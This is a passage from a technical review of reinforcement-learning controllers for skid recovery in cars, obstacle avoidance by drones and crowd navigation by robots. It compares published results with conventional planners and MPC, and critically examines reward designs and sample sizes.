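Ilie and colleagues tested whether racing experience helps a car out of a skid. They trained a policy for a simulated 1:10-scale car with PPO in two stages:

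1. The policy raced for 120 million steps on a track and its mirror image, with a reward for progress and a penalty for leaving the track. It learned to drift through corners without any reward for drifting.
2. The researchers kept the policy network but replaced the value function, which had learned to predict racing returns. They made the policy's actions more random again and trained it for another 50 million steps on recovery. Each run began in a straight lane with random sideslip, rotation and heading error.

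The car gained 100 points for recovering, and lost 50 for leaving the lane and 0.01 for each hundredth of a second that passed. The time penalty is tiny, so discounting probably supplied most of the incentive to recover quickly. With γ = 0.99, the default in their software, the 100 points are worth about 70 if the car recovers after 0.35 seconds and 45 if it takes 0.8 seconds.

To count as recovered, the car had to bring sideslip below about 4 degrees, rotation below 10 degrees per second and heading error below 5 degrees, among other limits. The limits on rates of change were so loose that a car could qualify while its rotation was changing fast enough to break the rotation limit a hundredth of a second later. Each run also ended as soon as the car qualified, so the results don't show whether it would have stayed under control.

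The test used 294 starting states, many of them far worse than any in training, with up to 80 degrees of sideslip and two rotations per second. One baseline was Stanley, a path tracker that steers according to the car's heading error and distance from the path. The last column covers the 38 states from which Stanley recovered.

| Controller | Recovered, of 294 | Average recovery time on Stanley's 38 states |
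| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanley path tracker | 38 | 0.79 s |
| MPC | 43 | 0.77 s |
| Racing, then recovery | 109 | 0.35 s |
| Racing only | 95 | 0.97 s |
| Recovery only | 94 | 0.35 s |
| Recovery only, wider range of starting states | 87 | 0.34 s |
| Recovery only, starting states that gradually got harder | 92 | 0.87 s |

(Each average leaves out the few states from which that controller failed.)

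The policy trained on both tasks recovered from only 37% of the states, but the researchers had widened the range until no controller could recover from the most extreme ones, so comparing the controllers is more informative than that percentage. Stanley recovered almost only when the car's rotation was already reducing the sideslip. The racing policy, which had never trained on recovery, also recovered from many states in which the rotation was increasing the sideslip.

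Practising recovery from more varied skids did not replace racing experience. However, the gain from racing was 15 states, and Ilie and colleagues report a single count for each method, so some of the gain could be due to a lucky training run.

The two conventional controllers were also weak baselines. Stanley only steers, and Ilie and colleagues set it to hold the car's initial speed. The MPC's tyre model didn't account for braking and accelerating reducing sideways grip. Ilie and colleagues say they don't claim to beat the best MPC that can drift.

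### The same skid on a real model car

For the real 1:10-scale car, the researchers fitted the simulator to measurements, varied the least certain values and repeated both stages of training. To reduce grip, they put 3D-printed covers on the tyres and drove the car on a smooth epoxy floor. They used recorded commands to put the car into a skid, then handed control to either the policy or the Stanley controller.

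| Starting state | Typical sideslip | Typical rotation | Typical speed | Learned policy recovered | Stanley recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 6° | 45°/s | 3.9 m/s | 30 of 30 (100%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Medium | 19° | 92°/s | 3.5 m/s | 28 of 29 (97%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Hard | 28° | 120°/s | 3.2 m/s | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |

The differences on the medium and hard states are far too large to be due to chance. They show that the learned skill transferred to real tyres, at least on one floor. The researchers did not run MPC on the real car, so the hardware results can't show how it compares with the learned controller.

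Speeds of 3.2 to 3.9 m/s in a car one-tenth the size correspond to about 36 to 44 km/h in a full-size car, because equivalent speeds scale with the square root of length, assuming the same grip. The lane width is a bigger problem, because 2.2 metres corresponds to 22 metres at full size, or about six ordinary lanes. A car that recovered within this lane could still have crossed into oncoming traffic on a real road.

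A motion-capture system also measured the car's position and orientation 200 times a second. A road car has to estimate its sideslip from its own sensors, and an error of a few degrees could matter a lot. Ilie and colleagues leave onboard sensing and curved roads to future work.

### Learning from bad demonstrations

Lee and Kong, at KAIST in South Korea, built a simulated test, based on a driver-training course, in which a car must recover from a skid and avoid stationary obstacles. A full-size car travels at about 70 km/h on a three-lane road with μ = 0.4 when a virtual plate kicks its rear sideways. Up to two obstacles stand 30 to 70 metres ahead. To succeed, the car has to avoid them and keep its sideslip below 1 degree for 100 steps, or five seconds.

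People are poor teachers here. The driver who supplied 21 minutes of demonstrations succeeded in only about 15% of 100 test runs. A policy that simply copied those demonstrations succeeded in 0.4%. Lee and Kong therefore copy a human action only if a learned value estimate rates it above the policy's own choice:

weight = max(Q(human action) − Q(policy's action), 0)

Q is like the value function, but it estimates the return after a particular action. If the policy's action has an estimated return of 10, a human action estimated at 12 gets a weight of 2. A human action estimated at 8 gets a weight of zero, so the policy does not learn from it. The method also adds the policy's own good runs to the demonstrations.

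This policy succeeded in 81.8% of 500 test runs, compared with 19.0% for reinforcement learning without demonstrations and 34.6% for BC-SAC, the Waymo method that always rewards similarity to the human. Lee and Kong judge, plausibly, that in 87 of the 91 failures the obstacles blocked the direction of the skid and no available action could have avoided a collision. With a real motorised steering wheel connected to the simulator, the success rate was still 78.2%.

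Lower road friction reduced success much more. When Lee and Kong reduced μ from 0.4 to 0.32 without retraining the policy, success fell to 37%. They explain that even full countersteering no longer produced enough sideways force. Perhaps no controller could have recovered from some of those skids, but a policy that works well on wet asphalt can't be assumed to work on ice. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) gives a simulated drifting policy the friction coefficient as an input, which could help, but a real car would have to estimate it before or during the skid.

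The policy was also sensitive to its reward. Raising the weight of the safety-distance term by 50% lowered the success rate to 65%, perhaps because the car became too cautious to make the necessary corrections. An early version exploited the simulator by turning the steering wheel at up to 18,000 degrees per second, so Lee and Kong limited the rate to 700.

### Oncoming cars at 1 m/s

In April 2026, Sivashangaran and colleagues reported a test with moving cars. Their policy earns 5T² at each step, where T is the throttle between 0 and 1, and loses 2 points if it jumps from full steering in one direction to full steering in the other. Collisions carry no explicit penalty, but a crash ends the run, so at full throttle and a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the policy loses up to 500 points of future reward. This is the hidden collision penalty that Honda and colleagues described.

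They trained one version to overtake 15 simulated race cars and another to drive round the track against them. Then they put both on a real 1:10-scale car at a model intersection. Another car approached from one of three directions, with ten trials per direction at 1 m/s.

| Controller | Avoided, car from the right | Avoided, head-on | Avoided, car from the left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPC with repelling forces round obstacles | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
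| Trained to overtake | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Trained against oncoming cars | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the side collisions, the learned policies were ahead by a single trial, which is no evidence of a difference. The head-on result, six collisions avoided against one, is more suggestive, and it makes sense that practice with oncoming cars would help. But ten trials leave wide uncertainty, and a policy that fails to avoid four head-on collisions out of ten is not reliable enough to serve as a safety system.

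MPC's simplified linear model and ten-step horizon are more plausible causes of its head-on failures than slow computation, which the researchers blame. Slow computation seems an unlikely cause at this speed because, even if both cars drove at 1 m/s, the gap between them would shrink by less than 3 centimetres during the 13.2 milliseconds that MPC needed.

The test also provides little evidence about driving at the limit of grip. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes another 1:10-scale car, with a wheelbase of 0.35 metres and front wheels that can turn by 26 degrees. At 1 m/s, its tightest turn requires a sideways acceleration of about 1.4 m/s², well below the 3.9 m/s² available even on Lee and Kong's slippery road. However, Sivashangaran and colleagues used the car's own laser scanner instead of motion capture, which makes their test more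 realistic in that respect.

### Full-size cars

Tóth and colleagues believe their policy was the first reward-trained one to make a real car drift. On a Hungarian proving ground, an ordinary controller brought a 302-kilowatt sports car up to 28 km/h and handed over to the policy, which had to reach and hold a circular drift at a sideslip of about 19 degrees. The policy worked on the real car after the team randomised the simulator further in response to early tests.

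In *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning*, Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues (2024) trained policies at Toyota Research Institute to drift along much more varied paths than a steady circle. They trained the policies in a simulator learned from recorded driving, then ran them on a Toyota GR Supra and a Lexus LC 500. The cars drifted through changing sets of waypoints without a precomputed path, at sideslip angles of up to 63 degrees, and came as close as 10 centimetres to their targets. This is the best evidence that a learned policy can control a full-size car with sliding tyres.

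These policies do not yet show that a car can avoid a collision in an emergency, because they started their slides on purpose, on a known course, while an emergency begins with an unplanned skid. A sliding car also takes up more of the road's width. At a sideslip of 40 degrees, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up about 4.3 metres across its direction of travel, which is more than a 3.5-metre lane.

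None of these drift, skid or intersection tests included a pedestrian. Lee and Kong's reward function deducts the same 50 points whether the car leaves the road, spins or hits an obstacle. On a city street, leaving the road could mean driving into people on the pavement, but training with this reward would not teach a policy to spin instead.

### Learned control against MPC

*High-Speed Cornering Control and Real-Vehicle Deployment for Autonomous Electric Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives reason for caution about the small-car results. The researchers tried a drifting U-turn with a full-size consumer electric car. The learned policy had completed the turn in simulation, but the real car hit the track boundary after 101 of the 180 degrees. The researchers mainly blame changes in grip as the sliding tyres heated up. With model predictive control (MPC) alone, the car reached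 142 degrees before it slid too far and stopped. When MPC corrected the learned policy's commands, the car completed the turn in 4.8 seconds.

Across these studies, the result depends a good deal on how well the MPC models the tyres:

| Study | Test | Learned policy | MPC | MPC's vehicle model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czechmanowski and colleagues | Racing, real 1:8 car | 5.77 s average lap | 5.80 s | Same as the training simulator |
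| Ilie and colleagues | Skid recovery, simulated 1:10 car | 109 of 294 | 43 of 294 | Sideways tyre force only |
| Sivashangaran and colleagues | Head-on avoidance, real 1:10 car | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Linear |
| Lee and Kong | Skid and obstacles, simulated full-size car | 100 of 100, by selection | 47 of 100 | Linear, 0.3 s horizon, no pedals |
| Zhao and colleagues | Drifting U-turn, real full-size car | 101° of 180° | 142° of 180° | Linear tyres |

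Lee and Kong tested whether MPC could follow 100 paths that their own policy had already driven successfully, so MPC could at best match the policy. MPC completed 47 of the paths, while a simpler controller that didn't plan ahead completed 71. MPC's lower score therefore probably reflects a poor model more than a weakness of planning.

The learned policies outperformed MPC most when the MPC controller used a simplified model, and the lead nearly vanished when both methods used the same detailed model. That model still ran fast enough on a small car with exact position measurements. In the earlier *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality* (Chisari, Liniger and colleagues, 2020), MPC even beat the simulation-trained racing policy on a miniature car. Three hours of real driving then brought the policy's lap times close to MPC's and halved its violations of the track limits.

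Combining a learned policy with MPC looks promising, since the policy can supply the manoeuvre and MPC can correct for errors in the simulator. But Zhao and colleagues had to match the bend to a stored one and compute the path before the car entered it, and there is no time to do that when a car hits black ice.

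## How well do drones trained by reward avoid obstacles?

Drones trained by reward now reach their goal in most real flights at 2 to 3 m/s among stationary obstacles, and in one outdoor test they reached it every time. Results get worse when the drone flies faster, or when the obstacles are closer together or moving. Part of the reason is that no controller can avoid an obstacle that the drone sees too late.

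### What is different about flying

A drone can fly over or under an obstacle as well as around it, but it must tilt to accelerate horizontally, and a fixed sensor tilts with it. *FLAP* (2026) describes simulated flights with a lidar (a laser scanner) that had a narrow vertical view. At high speed, the drone tilted so far that this view was below the flight path, and a conventional planner called SUPER completed less than 80% of the route in every trial.

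Small drones can also carry very little. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used a drone that weighs 56 grams with all its equipment. A common stereo depth camera alone weighs 72 grams, and the small graphics computers that larger drones use weigh another 70 to 100 grams and draw 10 to 25 watts.

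Depth cameras also have a short range. *A Survey on LiDAR-based Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2025) gives 3 to 5 metres for a widely used model, the Intel D435i, compared with tens to hundreds of metres for lidar. Their field of view is narrow too. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) tested imitation-trained policies on a simulated drone whose camera covers 73 degrees. In 26% to 36% of decisions, the policy chose a direction in which the camera had no valid depth reading at that moment.

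### How sight limits speed

Suppose a drone sees an obstacle at range R and has to stay at least r away from it. It flies at speed v, reacts after a delay t and can then brake at a. The stopping distance, which *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses for an air taxi, must fit into the available space:

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ R − r

Solving for v gives the highest speed from which the drone can still stop:

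v = a(√(t² + 2(R − r)/a) − t)

The drone can also swerve. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, calculate that moving sideways by y takes √(2y/a) seconds. If the drone has to finish that movement before it comes within r of the obstacle, then:

v ≤ (R − r)/(t + √(2y/a)) − u

Here u is the obstacle's approach speed. The table uses r = 0.8 metres, a stationary obstacle (u = 0) and a = 5.7 m/s², the horizontal acceleration of a drone tilted by 30 degrees in level flight. It leaves out the time the drone needs to tilt.

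| Sensing range | Delay | Top speed if it brakes | If it swerves by 0.8 m | If it swerves by 3 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m | 0.1 s | 5.5 m/s | 5.1 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| 4 m | 0.3 s | 4.6 m/s | 3.9 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
| 8 m | 0.1 s | 8.5 m/s | 11.4 m/s | 6.4 m/s |
| 20 m | 0.1 s | 14.2 m/s | 30.5 m/s | 17.1 m/s |
| 20 m | 0.3 s | 13.2 m/s | 23.1 m/s | 14.5 m/s |

A drone that can see only 4 metres ahead can't safely fly much faster than 5 m/s unless it can tilt further. Swerving becomes more useful as the drone sees farther, because the safe speed for swerving rises in proportion to the available distance, while the safe speed for braking rises roughly with its square root. Near a wide obstacle such as a wall, a drone with a short view is better off braking than swerving.

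A faster sensor raises a drone's safe speed only slightly, according to a calculation by Mandaokar and Rinner. They took sensor delays from *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, a 2019 analysis of how delay limits safe speed, and put them into a simpler swerving formula, with a 2-metre range and an acceleration of 10 m/s². Replacing an ordinary camera (26 milliseconds) with an event camera (7 milliseconds) raised the limit from 3.38 to 3.49 m/s, while doubling the range would double the limit.

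The drone's own response delay can be much longer than the sensor's. Lee's simulated drone took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a new speed command, then approached the new speed with a lag of 0.5 seconds. It therefore needs about 2.2 metres to stop from 3 m/s, whereas braking at 5.7 m/s² without delay would take 0.8 metres. *Localization matters too* (2024) shows that errors in the drone's estimate of its own position lower the safe speed further.

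### CAD2RL, cautious learning and Swift

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a policy entirely on images rendered from 3D computer models of buildings, then used it to fly a real drone indoors. Their network took one colour image and a possible action, and predicted the probability of a collision. The rendering was not especially realistic, but they varied it enough that the policy also worked on real images. *CAD2RL* was an early success for domain randomisation, though they describe the controller as specialised for following hallways and avoiding obstacles indoors. Kang, Belkhale and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Simulation*, combined simulated images with real flight data.

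*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) addressed the problem that real machines have to crash in order to learn. Its algorithm estimated both the probability of a collision and the uncertainty of that estimate. The vehicle moved slowly where uncertainty was high, so early crashes were gentle, and sped up as uncertainty fell. This reduced dangerous training collisions on a real drone and a radio-controlled car. Fast simulators have since removed most of the need to train this way, and none of the 2026 policies below learned by crashing a real drone. Slowing down in unfamiliar surroundings is still useful after training, however, because a simulator can't include everything.

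Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, tested a drone in forests and on snowy slopes, but trained it by imitation instead of reward. Its network learned in simulation to copy a planner with perfect information. The network took depth images as input because simulated and real depth images look much more alike than simulated and real colour images. The drone never crashed at 3 or 5 m/s, and it succeeded in 8 of 10 flights at 7 m/s and in 60% at 10 m/s. Both failures at 7 m/s happened because the drone was turning so fast that an obstacle entered its view very late.

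Swift, a drone-racing system that Kaufmann and colleagues published in 2023, used reinforcement learning to beat human champions. It flew a course it had trained on, so the result showed how fast and precise a learned controller can be but little about how it would handle unexpected obstacles. Newer policies are more versatile and can race on tracks they were not trained on.

### Pillars in a courtyard

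In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with PPO on a simulated drone of about 0.75 kg, then flew it on a commercial DJI Matrice 300, which weighs over 7 kg with its equipment. The transfer worked because the policy outputs only forward speed, climb speed and turning rate, and DJI's controller carries out these commands. The drone measured depth with a stereo camera with a range of up to 20 metres.

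The drone had to fly about 25 metres across a field or a courtyard, past pillars in one of three arrangements. It reached its goal in all 24 counted flights, averaging about 2.6 m/s in winds of up to 14 km/h. In 18 of these flights, it estimated its position from the camera and motion sensors, and it stopped an average of 2.3 metres from the true goal because that estimate drifted. In the other six, satellite positioning reduced the error to 0.8 metres.

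This is the strongest outdoor result for a reward-trained drone in the three 2026 avoidance studies, but 24 flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. A drone that failed on 10% of flights would complete 24 without a failure about one time in twelve. The speed was also undemanding, because with a 0.3-second delay the drone could stop from 2.6 m/s in about 1.4 metres, a small part of its 20-metre view.

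Simulated runs at higher speeds, among walls and panels as well as pillars, were less successful:

| Maximum speed | Successes, out of 1,000 runs | Crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m/s | 989 | 10 |
| 5 m/s | 943 | 44 |
| 6 m/s | 878 | 110 |
| 7 m/s | 780 | 265 |

The published outcomes at 7 m/s add up to 1,100 instead of 1,000. If only one figure is wrong, the true success rate at that speed is between 68% and 78%. Dutta and colleagues explain that the policy has too little memory to steer the drone back out of a dead end.

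The reward is surprisingly lenient about crashes and near misses. The published values are 2 points for reaching the goal, 0.08 for a crash and −1 for running out of time. If the signs are right, hovering until time runs out scores worse than flying into a pillar. The separate penalty for closeness is only about 0.0001 points per step at a distance of 2 metres. The policy's safety margin probably comes mainly from the definition of a crash. Training ended a run whenever the drone came within 1.25 metres of an obstacle, so the drone missed out on the 2 points for the goal.

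### Obstacles that move

A single depth image shows where a person is but not where they are going. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, give their policy the last 15 depth images and train it to predict danger in each direction. For each obstacle, the simulator calculates when the drone and the obstacle will be closest if neither changes speed or direction. If they will be closest after t seconds, at a distance d, the risk is:

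e^(−αt) × (1 − d/r)²

Here r is the safety radius, α sets how quickly the risk fades with time, and the risk is zero if d is larger than r. If r is 1.5 metres and α is 0.5, a pedestrian who will hit the drone in two seconds has a risk of 0.37, and one who will pass a metre away in two seconds has a risk of 0.04. The network learns to predict these values from depth images alone, and the policy receives the predictions in flight. The reward also subtracts points for the highest true risk.

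Mei and colleagues tested the policy in simulated corridors, 30 metres long and 10 metres wide, where the moving obstacles travelled at 1 to 5 m/s. P2M also learns from reward but has an all-round lidar, while the new policy has only a forward-facing depth camera. FAPP is a conventional system that tracks obstacles and plans a path around them. Each method made 20 attempts per corridor.

| Obstacles | Mei and colleagues | P2M | FAPP |
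| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 stationary, 10 moving | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 15 stationary, 15 moving | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 20 stationary, 20 moving | 65% | 60% | 30% |
| 25 stationary, 25 moving | 55% | 40% | 20% |
| 35 moving | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 50 stationary | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The new policy beat P2M by only one to three flights per corridor, so that lead could be due to chance. Its lead over FAPP is convincing where many obstacles move, but it disappears among stationary ones. FAPP was also limited to 3.5 m/s, while the new policy aimed for 5 m/s. Removing the risk predictions lowered success from 55% to 40% in the corridor with 25 moving and 25 stationary obstacles, and from 50% to 30% in the one with 35 moving obstacles, which suggests that the predictions help.

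Even the best policy failed in half its flights among 35 moving obstacles. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable at the speeds it flew. If an obstacle approaches head-on at 3 m/s, a drone with the 4-metre view and 0.1-second delay in the speed table must fly no faster than about 2 m/s to swerve in time. Mei and colleagues' drone averaged between 3.2 and 4.0 m/s in its successful flights among moving obstacles.

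They also flew a real drone with a D435i camera among trees, boxes and pedestrians. In one flight, a person stepped out from behind an obstacle, and the drone braked to a hover and then went round them. They do not report the number of flights or failures, so the tests show that the behaviour transfers to a real drone but not how reliable it is.

A conventional controller has achieved better real-world results on a simpler task, avoiding thrown balls without also having to find a path through clutter. Mandaokar and Rinner's drone used a control barrier function and radar, which measures an obstacle's speed directly. It avoided the balls in all 39 untethered outdoor manoeuvres, while hovering or flying at up to 5 m/s, with closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s.

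### A 56-gram drone

Ou and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, built the smallest of these drones, a Crazyflie with an event camera. Each pixel of an event camera registers changes in brightness, so the camera mostly shows moving edges. It uses only milliwatts of power and barely blurs when the drone turns quickly. The whole policy runs on a 9-gram processor board and sets a forward speed and a turning rate 13 times a second. The drone stays at a fixed height, so it can't fly over or under an obstacle.

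Simulating an event camera normally requires rendering many ordinary images and comparing them, which takes 6.9 milliseconds per observation. Ou and colleagues instead calculate how the edges of obstacles move across the camera's view, which takes 17 microseconds. Training with PPO took 34 minutes, and they estimate that the same number of steps with rendered images would take about 200 days.

The drone then crossed three indoor courses of 5 to 10 metres without further training. It had to reach the goal without touching anything.

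| Course | Flights that reached the goal |
| --- | --- |
| Poles and boxes | 5 of 5 |
| Longer course with block towers, plants and screens | 5 of 6 |
| Compact course with tight passages | 4 of 6 |

Both crashes on the last course happened in tightly cluttered spots. Overall, 14 of 17 flights (82%) succeeded. With so few flights, the true success rate on such courses could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 95%.

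The event camera saves weight, but in simulation, drones trained by the same method succeeded in 83% of flights with event images and 100% with perfect depth images. In rooms with heavily patterned surfaces, where the event camera picks up many irrelevant edges, the rates were 70% and 97%. Real depth cameras are noisier than the simulated one, so the difference between real cameras may be smaller.

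The reward may also have contributed to the crashes in tight spaces. It subtracts up to 1.3 points as the drone comes within 0.8 metres of an obstacle, but restores them as the drone moves away. Apart from a small effect of discounting, a close pass therefore doesn't reduce the total reward unless it ends in a crash, which subtracts 10 points. Unlike the term Hao used for the robot arm, this reward gives the policy little incentive to keep a wide margin.

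### Why racing and avoidance conflict

A racing drone has to fly through gates whose frames are also obstacles. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* that a reward for staying clear of obstacles encourages the drone to fly round the gate instead of through it. Without such a reward, the drone takes the fastest line and clips obstacles along the way.

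They balanced the two by making the penalty for flying close to obstacles small compared with the reward for progress. The drone earns 5 points for each gate and 0.9 points for each metre towards the next one. It loses 4 points in a crash and roughly 0.02 points for each step it spends half a metre from an obstacle. Passing close to a gate's frame for a few steps therefore lowers the score far less than missing the gate. Even so, removing the small penalty cut the average success rate in simulation from 100% to 37%.

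The order of training mattered even more. The drone first learned each empty track at low speed, then the same track with obstacles, and finally a denser version at full speed. When Sun and colleagues skipped these stages, the drone failed every test run.

On a real 0.58 kg drone with a depth camera, the policies completed all nine flights, three on each of three tracks, at up to 8 m/s. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position and speed. Nine successes are weak evidence of reliability. In simulation, the success rate fell to between 70% and 80% when there were five obstacles between gates instead of two.

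That drone can fly faster when it sees only a short distance ahead because its motors produce almost two and a half times its weight in thrust. If it tilts by 66 degrees, it can accelerate horizontally at about 22 m/s² without losing height. If it can see 4 metres ahead and starts braking after a delay of 0.1 seconds, it could stop within that distance from nearly 10 m/s. At such a tilt, though, a fixed forward camera points mostly at the ground or the sky.

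Racing also rewards memorising the track. Sun and colleagues' policies can handle new obstacles and slightly displaced gates, but not a new track layout. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, tested policies trained on a single track. They added a gate on the path that one policy already flew. The policy didn't need to change course, but it crashed after passing the new gate. On a new track, another policy made a right turn after the first gate because the training track had turned right there.

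To address this, they trained the policy on many generated tracks at once and replaced a track when the policy stopped improving on it. The resulting policy completed 69.8% of unseen tracks in simulation, or 60.8% when it used images. An earlier method designed for unseen tracks completed 2.4%, and policies trained on a single track completed none. On four standard tracks, the new policy was about 15% slower than policies trained for each one. It also completed all four on a real drone, although it had not trained on them.

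Training on varied tracks makes a drone somewhat slower but much more likely to succeed on a new course. Green and colleagues did not test the policy with obstacles. They cite December 2025 work by Yu and colleagues on unknown, cluttered tracks, in which the rules against collisions become stricter as training proceeds.

### Learning through differentiable physics

Reinforcement learning relies on trial and error to find which changes to an action improve the score. If the simulator's equations are differentiable, a training algorithm can calculate those changes directly.

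A drone flying at 5 m/s towards the edge of a tree 3 metres ahead will reach it in 0.6 seconds. A constant sideways acceleration a moves the drone ½ × a × 0.6² = 0.18a metres in that time, so each additional 1 m/s² adds 18 centimetres of clearance. The algorithm passes this derivative back through the simulation to the network's weights, so it can calculate how to change the commands from a single simulated flight. PPO receives only the score, so it needs many flights with different accelerations to estimate the same derivative from noisy results.

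The method needs a score that changes smoothly. With a fixed crash penalty, a drone that hits a tree squarely loses as many points as one that hits it ten centimetres off-centre, so the derivative is zero and gives no direction for improvement. Designers have to use something like distance to the obstacle instead. The derivative also describes only the effect of small changes, so it may push the drone further to the left of a tree when the only way through is on the right. Random exploration could find that route.

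The results so far don't settle which method is better. DiffPhys, which learns this way, did worse than the reward-trained Zhejiang drone, but that drone also had a safety filter. Sun and colleagues suggest combining the efficiency of differentiable physics with the exploration of reinforcement learning to handle new race tracks.

### Classical planners are still faster in forests

A classical planner builds a map from sensor data and searches it for a path the drone can fly. In 2021, Loquercio and colleagues found this too slow. One such planner, FastPlanner, took 65 milliseconds to process each image on a desktop computer, while their network took 10. FastPlanner also sometimes needed two or three images before it added an obstacle to its map. In a simulated forest, both methods succeeded in every flight at 3 m/s. At 10 m/s, the network succeeded in 60% of flights and FastPlanner in none.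 This was a hard test for FastPlanner, which its developers had only demonstrated at up to 3 m/s.

Planners with lidar have done much better. These are the results of real flights among obstacles:

| System | Method | Main sensor | Highest reported speed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Bubble Planner* (2022) | Planner | Lidar | 13.7 m/s | 12 of 12 forest flights |
| *HEPP* (2025) | Planner | Lidar for positioning | Over 11 m/s | Several forest flights, no count |
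| *MIGHTY* (2025) | Planner | Lidar | 6.7 m/s | No collisions, no count |
| Loquercio and colleagues | Imitation | Depth camera | 10 m/s average | 60% at that speed |
| Sun and colleagues | Reward | Depth camera, motion capture | 8 m/s | 9 of 9 on known tracks |
| Dutta and colleagues | Reward | Depth camera | 2.7 m/s average | 24 of 24 outdoors |

The Zhejiang drone reached 7.5 m/s in a forest. The fastest forest flights therefore used planners, but lidar has a much longer range than a depth camera and the forests differed in density, so the comparison doesn't show which method would be faster with the same sensor.

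A planner can also be designed to allow for obstacles it hasn't detected. *FASTER* (2020) describes one that plans a fast path through unexplored space but always keeps a second path through space known to be free. If an obstacle appears behind a corner, the drone takes the second path. In simulation, this backup made no difference at 4 m/s or less but was crucial from about 6 m/s, when the drone no longer had time to replan. A policy trained by reward has to learn such caution from crashes at blind corners, and none of the 2026 avoidance studies separately measures whether its policy did.

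Reward-trained policies make the most sense where many obstacles move at once, or where a drone can't carry a lidar or the computer to process its data, as with the 56-gram Crazyflie. A larger drone can carry both, and planners that use lidar have so far performed better than reward-trained policies in flight among trees.

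## How do wheeled, legged and humanoid robots learn to avoid people and falls?

Unlike a tree in a drone's path, people react to a robot. A pedestrian who sees a delivery robot coming may step aside, speed up, stop or keep reading a phone, depending partly on how the robot moves. Robots with legs can also fall, possibly onto someone nearby.

### Why a cautious robot stops moving

A conventional planner predicts where each person will go and then looks for a path through the remaining space. If it allows for each person to stray from the predicted path at up to 0.5 m/s in any direction, that person could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of half a metre after one second and one metre after two. In a randomly spread crowd with 0.8 people per square metre, these circles leave 53% of the floor free after one second but only 8% after two. The planner then finds no safe path and the robot stops,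 although a person in the same spot would keep walking and rely on others to make room.

This is the freezing robot problem. One remedy is a planner that expects people to cooperate, which *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) tested in 488 runs through real crowds. The planner performed about as well as human operators at densities close to 0.8 people per square metre. A planner without this expectation was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

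That planner used a statistical model of human movement. With reinforcement learning, a robot can instead learn from simulated encounters how much room others will make.

### CADRL

A line of work at MIT began with CADRL, short for collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to groups and to pedestrian customs. Simulated robots that share one value function meet in random encounters, and each learns that the others will do part of the avoiding. The robot chooses its velocity in three steps:

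1. It lists the velocities it could take.
2. For each one, it predicts where everybody will be a moment later if the others keep their present velocity.
3. It scores each outcome with the value function, which is higher the sooner the robot can reach its goal, and subtracts a penalty for coming too close. It then takes the velocity with the best score.

Self-play alone doesn't determine which side robots pass on. Chen and colleagues added a small penalty that applies, for example, when an oncoming person is one to four metres ahead on the robot's right. In simulated tests with two robots, this raised the share of encounters that followed the right-hand custom from 90% to 98% for passing and from 37% to 83% for overtaking. The average delay compared with a straight path rose only from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds. It was 0.46 seconds with ORCA, a geometric method that finds the smallest change in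 velocity that avoids a collision, assuming the others also do their share to avoid it.

The real robot then drove to ten goals in a busy university building at 1.2 m/s, about walking pace, among students and tourists who had not been recruited for the test. A safety driver walked behind it and never had to intervene. The goals were more than 50 metres apart on average, and about ten people a minute came within 2 metres, so the robot passed roughly 70 people in seven minutes of driving. This is encouraging, but a robot that hit one in every 50 people it passed would still have about a one in four chance of passing 70 without contact.

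### A changing number of people

The prediction in the second step ignores how others will respond, which partly brings back the assumption behind freezing. It also had to look one second ahead for training to work, and a pedestrian walks more than a metre in that time. *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2019) describes a case where the value function rightly favoured a turn. The separate collision check penalised the turn because it assumed that the other robot would hold its course, so the robot went straight on, which was slower for both robots.

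The trained policy outputs a speed and a turn directly. During training, some of the other robots stood still or never reacted, so the policy could not depend on all of them cooperating.

Crowds vary in size, but an ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs. The 2017 network had room for three neighbours and filled empty places with marked copies of the nearest one. Everett and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of network built for sequences such as sentences. At each decision, it processes each neighbour's position, velocity, size and distance in turn, updating a summary of 64 numbers after each neighbour. The rest of the network receives only the final summary, which is the same length for two people or twenty. The nearest person comes last because the summary may lose some information about earlier entries.

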